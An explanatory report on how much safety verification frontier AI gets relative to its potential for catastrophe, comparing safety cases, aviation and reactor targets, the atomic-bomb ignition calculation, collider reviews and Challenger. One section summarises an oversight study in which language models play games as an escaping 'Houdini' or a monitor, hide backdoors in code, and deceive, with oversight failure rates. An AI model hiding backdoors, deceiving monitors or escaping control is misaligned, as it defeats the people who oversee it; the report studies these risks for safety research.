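# Does the Verification Effort Behind Advanced AI Match Its Potential for Existential Harm?

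## How safety effort is matched to possible harm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build one, and some of their leaders have said it could end humanity. Makers of airliners and nuclear reactors spend years showing that their machines are safe before the public depends on them. It is an open question how much work of that kind should come before AGI, and whether developers do enough of it now.

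People worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Much of the worry concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned AGI could do great damage, and people might be unable to correct a badly aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament, that researchers disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Most of the practical evidence comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

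### Assurance and the safety case

Safety engineers aim at assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will stay within stated limits of risk. A developer's own confidence is not enough, even if it is correct, because it gives no one else a reason to agree. Verification effort is the time, staff, computing power and outside review that go into showing that a system is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want confidence that could satisfy people who strongly distrust AI companies. They argue that published information alone cannot provide it, since many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

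Developers in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The objectives define "safe enough". In their sketch for a current AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert consultations, reports from outsiders who tried to break the system) supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. For example, the sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it. If the model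 improves beyond that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer's argument, called a safety case, must support a conclusion about outcomes. A list of good practices is not enough, because a statement such as "We tested the model with the best available techniques" only describes a process.

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Buhl and colleagues write that before then, assurance in such industries mostly meant following fixed design rules, and that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that this made firms think hard about safety. Some engineers say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review.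 Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object more specifically that most AI versions of these arguments concern the moment of release, when the developer has tested the finished model and found nothing intolerable. Aircraft makers can defend an engine by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design, and the fact that test planes did not crash is only one part of their argument. If this criticism is right, a big testing budget at the end of a project cannot make up for choices that nobody examined during training.

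### Risk, confidence and effort

The size of a risk, the confidence that an estimate of the risk deserves, and the effort that went into earning that confidence are three different things. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the first two with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. The records show that on 1 in 20 of the days for which this forecaster predicted sun, the sun did not last, so the forecaster can be 95% confident in this claim about the weather. The 95% measures the reliability of the forecasting. Similarly, "the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million" is a claim about an AI system, and a reader may have good or poor grounds for believing it.

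Barrett and colleagues write the relation as

P(safe) = f(P(claim), P(confidence))

where P(safe) is the degree of belief that the deployed system will be safe, P(claim) is the probability of safety that the developer asserts, and P(confidence) is the confidence that the supporting argument deserves. They leave the function f open. A developer can make a very strong claim on shakier grounds, or a weaker claim on firmer ones.

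Suppose a developer's safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, and a reviewer is 95% confident that the argument is sound. If the argument is unsound, it sets no limit on the risk, and the reviewer thinks the risk would then be 1 in 100. The overall risk is therefore about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

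More effort can increase confidence in a safety case, but the effort required rises quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case about whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven independent components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubt that developers could reach such levels, especially where a component depends on a judgement about the future. A complete safety case has far more components. With 100, on the same assumptions, each would need about 99.95% confidence. Supporting the same claim with several different arguments might help, since one could then fail without invalidating the conclusion.

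Effort is also a poor measure of safety. Testing makes a system safer only if someone finds a fault and fixes it, and a thorough test may well leave people less confident than before. Hours and budgets are some evidence of how seriously a developer took a danger, but they are not enough to determine how large it is.

### Big bang, low bar

The worse a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle, called proportionality, is the usual way to decide how much confidence in safety is enough. In its simplest version, the expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A disaster ten times as deadly as another is therefore an equal risk only if it is one tenth as likely.

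The philosopher Huw Price thinks well-qualified people forget this principle because it has no catchy name. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) offers the title as a slogan, hoping it will do for risk what "correlation is not causation" does for statistics. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

Price begins with ordinary institutions, which already adjust the burden of proof to the harm a mistake would do. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, he points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks in order to miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could lead to eight billion deaths, compared with seven in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, his main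 historical example. Leading scientists in the field are among those giving the warning. Price therefore argues that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger bears the heavier burden of proof, and that even a sceptical expert has to ask how likely it is that the sceptics are wrong. He does not claim to know whether the danger is real.

He suggests 1 in 10 million as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He bases this on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year. That is one accident in roughly 12 million flights, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million.

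The comparison is certainly crude, because the figure is a rate per flight and it is not obvious whether a "flight" for AGI is a training run, a release or a year of use. The figure is also lenient for extinction, since the sample threshold from Buhl and colleagues uses the same 1 in 10 million, per year, for an event that kills 1,000 people. A strictly proportional rule would go much lower. If an air accident kills 200 people, a disaster that kills eight billion is 40 million times as deadly, and the matching probability is 1 in 400 trillion, which is too low for any test to support.

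This leads to the objection that the principle would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, multiplying it by its tiny probability still seems to favour handing over the wallet. In the same way, anyone could block any project by describing a large enough disaster. Price grants that the objection is reasonable, and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster "are very far from tiny".

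Price's argument is effective against the *Nature* editorial. If serious researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several percent, the risk deserves attention without any exotic arithmetic. The argument is less helpful to someone deciding whether to switch a system on. If years of work brought the estimate down from 5% to one in a million, the probability would be small enough for the objection to apply again, and Price gives no rule for when that work can stop, apart from his crude bound. Taking a risk seriously and going ahead in spite of it require different standards, and his argument is much stronger on the first. The principle also counts only the harm from failure, so it leaves out what people would lose by waiting for the benefits of AGI.

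Some critics object that engineers have real failure data, while the probabilities for AI are guesswork. Price replies that this is a difference of degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no data from large statistical trials either, and because doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers must work with rough expert judgements.

### How aircraft and car makers decide what is enough

Engineers in older industries usually look up how much safety effort a system needs in a standard, rather than working it out from first principles. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, sorts software by the worst outcome its failure could cause. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories, from "Catastrophic", which could mean multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to "No Effect". Each category has a matching assurance level, from A for the worst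 to E for the mildest, and the level determines which objectives the developer must meet at each stage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets the binding airworthiness rules. Companies may use another method, but those that choose DO-178C must follow it in every respect that applies.

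Under ISO 26262, the equivalent for electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how easily a driver could keep control. They use these ratings to assign a level from A to D or to decide that ordinary quality management is enough. According to itemis, a software company that works with the standard, higher levels have stricter requirements for test coverage and for the independence of the people who verify the work.

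These standards set how much effort a given level of potential harm requires. An engineer usually cannot measure the probability that a complicated program will fail once in a billion hours. Barrett and colleagues describe how a developer can instead support a claim about probability indirectly, by showing that the work followed a standard that defines the relevant probabilities. The developer then knows what the job requires and roughly when it is finished.

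### No such scale for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI had no standard of this kind in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough, which they did in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published such policies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) explains that companies could not simply adopt an existing standard for AI risk because those standards predate general-purpose AI and are updated less often than the companies' own policies.

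The gap remained in early December 2026, though several groups were trying to fill it. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to help draft an American framework for the unique risks of frontier AI. An international project on AI model safety was a preliminary work item in May, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, hopes to establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to have their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would cover pre-release testing and the certification of outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain undefined, according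 to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

Some AI standards exist, but they do not set a scale for matching safety effort to possible harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks and document its decisions. The certificate confirms that a company has such a process but guarantees nothing about how its models behave, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). A European standard published in July 2026 covers how providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category in the EU's AI Act, organise and document their quality controls. California's law on frontier AI does not set a scale either. Under the law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get powers to check the companies'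 claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

AI's closest equivalent to aviation's software levels is the set of four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which grade how far an outsider can trust an audit. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The proposal recommends the first level, which it equates with the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. Aircraft makers can already meet level A, which applies to software that could bring down a plane, but nobody could yet audit AGI at the highest AI Assurance Level, even if everyone agreed that it belonged there.

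Part of the difficulty is the technology. Car engineers rate one function at a time, such as braking, in known conditions, whereas millions of people use a frontier model for whatever they like. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Few people in the industry deny that safety effort should match possible harm. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) states that "external scrutiny should increase as risk grows", and asks governments to set the standards. But there is no agreed account of how much scrutiny goes with how much risk.

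### Five questions

The way to compare dangerous projects without a common scale is to ask the same questions about each. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, several of which closely match these questions.

1. What probability of disaster did people judge acceptable? Such a figure is a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. The committee found that the UK has not defined any for AI.
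2. Who chose it? The committee holds that decisions about the risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to parliament. In the absence of a standard, the choice falls to the developer.
3. What evidence did they gather? This covers the tests and calculations themselves, how much effort went into them, and how much confidence they earned.
4. Who checked the evidence independently? Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry.
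5. Who could stop the project? The AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to share, but it is not a regulator, and the committee found that the UK lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

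## Safety calculations before the first atomic bomb and the particle colliders

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some of the physicists who built the bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Half a century later, other physicists had to consider whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. Both groups relied on calculation, because a direct test could have caused the disaster. They left a record of what they calculated, who checked it and how much risk they would accept.

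### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, aimed to release energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, realised that the explosion might be hot enough to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if nitrogen nuclei fused and heated their neighbours enough to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb, took a train to Michigan to discuss this privately with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, as Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

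Hans Bethe headed the project's theoretical division and was an authority on fusion, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and concluded that runaway fusion was extremely unlikely.

Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report, LA-602, dates from August 1946, a year after the test, and it is unclear how closely it follows the wartime reasoning. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

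1. A bomb heats a body of air until the nitrogen nuclei move fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse. Each fusion releases energy.
2. The hot nuclei collide with electrons and pass some of this energy on to them.
3. The electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.
4. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away.

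Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their worst case, any two nuclei that touched would react, and each reaction would release as much energy as the most powerful one they thought could matter. Energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter and was uncomfortably small at around 100 billion degrees.

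No bomb they had in mind could have come close to that. It would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of material. And in a fireball that big, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off even more energy, which would put the reaction out within a few hundred metres. (Physicists call this kind of collision Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.)

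*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* still allowed a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way. It called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who reviewed the episode, nevertheless considers the refutation fairly definitive. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the report also considered hydrogen in steam from the oceans and found it less dangerous than nitrogen.

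The people building the bomb checked this work themselves, and the report stayed secret until 1973. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, wrote to Bethe in 1946 that the case for running even a slight risk of this kind looked very weak to an outsider. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, redid the analysis and found that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. The oceans would ignite only if they held 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons.

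### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number, three in a million, comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Kent and Ball both describe Buck's article directly and give the number as three in a million, so this report uses that figure. Later writers have misquoted it. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives "one in three million", which is nine times smaller, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is ten times larger. Three in a million was the highest risk Compton said he would accept, and only the words "slightly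 less" described a calculated result.

Probably no one ever calculated such a result. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster, and Kent could not see how to derive one from it. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but in the 1970s he wrote that it was "simply impossible".

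The interview is also suspect. Ball points out that many of Compton's quotations in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent thinks Compton probably made the statement, since Compton never corrected a published claim that he had gambled with the future of humanity.

If Kent is right, Compton thought a risk of three in a million was just about acceptable in a war against the Nazis. Nobody outside a secret project had any say in whether to take it. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk of that size meant an expected loss of around 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. It is 30 times the "very crude upper bound" that Price suggests for AI.

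### The collider reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek remarked in print that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new form of matter. A strangelet with the wrong properties could turn the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this disaster "not plausible", but the press covered it anyway, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk.

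Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, to examine the danger, and they reported their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz published a separate analysis, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. Both groups gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist or that RHIC could not make them. They also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. The Moon has survived, so such collisions are probably harmless.

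One weakness of this argument is that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and would probably break up before it came to rest. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost stationary and have time to grow. Dar and his colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up. They used the number of stellar explosions that astronomers see to calculate that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

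*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a possible gap that Kent found here too. If strangelets last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made at RHIC could destroy the Earth, while those made in space would decay before they reached a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that such flaws do not affect the theoretical arguments.

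Kent mainly objected to the level of risk that the reviewers found reassuring. With six billion people on Earth, a limit of 2 in 100 million allows for 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from Brookhaven's reviewers was 1 in 100,000, which allows for 60,000. Their first version had put it at 1 in 10,000 and called even that "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they withdrew after Kent objected. Dar's group had claimed it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that time their limit adds up to roughly 100%, so it does not rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

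These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. The mistakes show that excellent physicists could misjudge what a small probability means when the possible harm is this large. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* stresses that the mistakes do not show that RHIC was dangerous.

Kent calculated that, to match existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of global catastrophe should be no more than about 1 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, even if future generations are not counted. The reviewers' most cautious limit was a billion times higher. He also wanted society to agree on a threshold before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. As he understood it, the US government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version of the review, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again after the review was revised.

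For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, the main worry was that it might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, himself a CERN physicist, answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which would still count if the ones before it failed:

- Several different theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth or a star. Since the Earth and the stars have survived, such black holes must be harmless.
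- If black holes were both stable and uncharged, any that could eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. Mangano did mention odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

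Nobody can be that sure of anything in a long scientific argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. They write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. This fills in the relation between a claim and the confidence it deserves, which Barrett and colleagues left open for AI safety cases.

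Suppose a report calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in a million

The real risk is about a thousand times the reported one, and lowering the calculated figure from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ would make almost no difference.

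A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. The strangelet calculation by Dar's group had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the calculation would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the group reported.

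Bomb designers made a mistake of this kind in 1954, even though they understood the basic physics and knew the stakes were high. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

RHIC's safety argument also had a flaw, which went unnoticed for five years while the machine ran. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using data on when planets form, and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

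That episode also shows the limits of the argument, because the conclusion held up once Tegmark and Bostrom had repaired the flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning can easily reach a true conclusion, so the total risk depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the safety reasoning fails. In the example above, changing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. They argue only that anyone who sets it very low needs a reason.

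For the LHC, they assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The collider would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified such a figure, and that the existing safety report should not be the last word. They recommended more independent arguments, like the three about black holes, and separate teams to repeat the calculations and look for dangers. CERN still started the LHC in 2008.

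Like Price, Ord and colleagues face the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That reply works only when there is no mechanism at all by which the action could cause a catastrophe.

### A Compton constant for AI

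Tegmark returned to the subject in 2025, when he and three of his students at MIT proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. He told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate it, and that it was not enough for them to feel good about their systems. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments might find the political will for global safety rules.

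The proposal comes at the end of the paper by Engels and colleagues, which is mostly about scalable oversight, the idea that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. They had 14 language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini", and used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role. Under the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

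Instead of using a weak model to supervise a very strong one directly, developers might have a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which could then check the next, and so on. This works only if every check succeeds. Engels and colleagues next worked out, in theory, the best number of steps for each game, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer.

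| Game | What happens | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One secret killer hides among five villagers, who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a fault in a working program, and an inspector looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

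The figure of about 90% is the failure rate in the last two games. Debate has a much lower failure rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Tegmark has described the result more strongly than the paper does. In a debate published by The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said that control failed 92% of the time in "our most optimistic scenario", and put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies are allowed to launch superintelligence without approval. At a 400-point gap, though, the paper's failure rates range from 48.3% in its most optimistic game to 90.6% in its worst, and they rise as the gap widens.

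There are more basic reasons not to read 90% as the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so even the 400-point results extrapolate beyond the data. The models were told to deceive, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Stronger models were hardly any better at escaping than weaker ones, which would be odd if the game measured a real ability to escape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They present the work as a first step and say that estimating the Compton constant would require more realistic tests.

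So the number does not deserve the trust that physicists give to LA-602. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller relied on well-tested laws, and where they lacked knowledge, they could assume the worst and still show that the fire would go out. No known law connects success at Mafia with control of a superintelligence, and nobody knows what the worst case would be. Developers can at least test AI systems gradually, which the physicists could not do with atmospheric ignition.

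A better estimate would still be useful, partly because opinions differ widely. Engels and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Ball later said he had made the figure up on the spot. Bethe believed Compton had done much the same with his estimate.

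How often developers take the risk also matters. If they took a 10% risk of losing control once a year, the chance that they were still in control would fall below 50% after about six and a half years. At 1% a year, it would take 69 years.

The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies to a calculation that puts the risk at 90%. Someone who thinks the calculation has only a one in ten chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 0.01%, should estimate the overall risk at about 9%. For that estimate to stay below 1%, they would have to be about 99% sure that the calculation is unsound.

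## Spacecraft, airliners and reactors as a standard for AGI

The physicists who ruled out atmospheric ignition could rely on a calculation because they knew the relevant laws. Spacecraft, airliners and reactors are too complicated to verify by calculation alone, so engineers also use testing, backup systems and outside review. Some people think AGI developers should do the same. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is one of the best-documented failures of this approach.

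### The Challenger launch

*Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one joint. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that at the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

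The history of solid-fuel rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Each shuttle used two of these rockets, and Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate of each below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

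Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up.

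On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and in a telephone conference with NASA that evening the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. Testimony in the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes what followed. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

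Lund told the commission that the company normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, its staff had instead tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch, had no data to quantify the danger. A safety case requires evidence that a system is safe, so the lack of data would have been a reason to wait. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objection, or that a NASA project manager had waived a restriction on the boosters for six flights in a row.

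Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how risky the shuttle had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, the last of which was *Challenger*'s. The 2014 paper also estimates that a thorough risk analysis just before that flight would have shown only a fifth of the true risk, mainly because nobody yet appreciated the dangers that would destroy *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*.

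### Numerical targets

Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor until 1975. Before then, American regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and did not say how much risk was left, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisers proposed numerical goals. One was that large-scale melting of the fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

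The advisers did not go much lower because they doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much smaller figure with high confidence, given possible earthquakes, sabotage and several failures at once. They proposed a separate limit on how often melted fuel would lead to a large release of radiation, so that safety would not depend entirely on preventing the melt. They also gave accidents that kill many people at once slightly more weight than would be proportional to the number of deaths. In 1997 the NRC's staff still used 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as the objective for core damage, alongside a separate objective for large early releases (NRC, 1997).

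For airliners, the target is less than one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that could cause a fatal crash. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where this comes from. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to get below one. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up only a hundredth of that allowance:

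(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per hour

The 100 is an assumption, so the famous figure is partly a convention.

Other industries accept quite different risks. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, lists approximate failure rates for several safety standards, including the one for cars. A former ExxonMobil engineer gives figures for refineries and spaceflight in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). (MIRI is a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.)

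| Field | Event | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | One failure that could cause a fatal crash | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Cars | Failure of a function at the most critical level | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| US reactors | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Oil refineries | A death from any single source of risk | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| NASA crewed flights | Loss of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission |

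NASA can accept much more risk than an airline because astronauts know the danger and choose to face it. Feynman complained that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. The risks of AGI would fall mostly on people who never agreed to them, so the airline figure is the fairer comparison. As of December 2025, the former ExxonMobil engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

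### How engineers meet the targets

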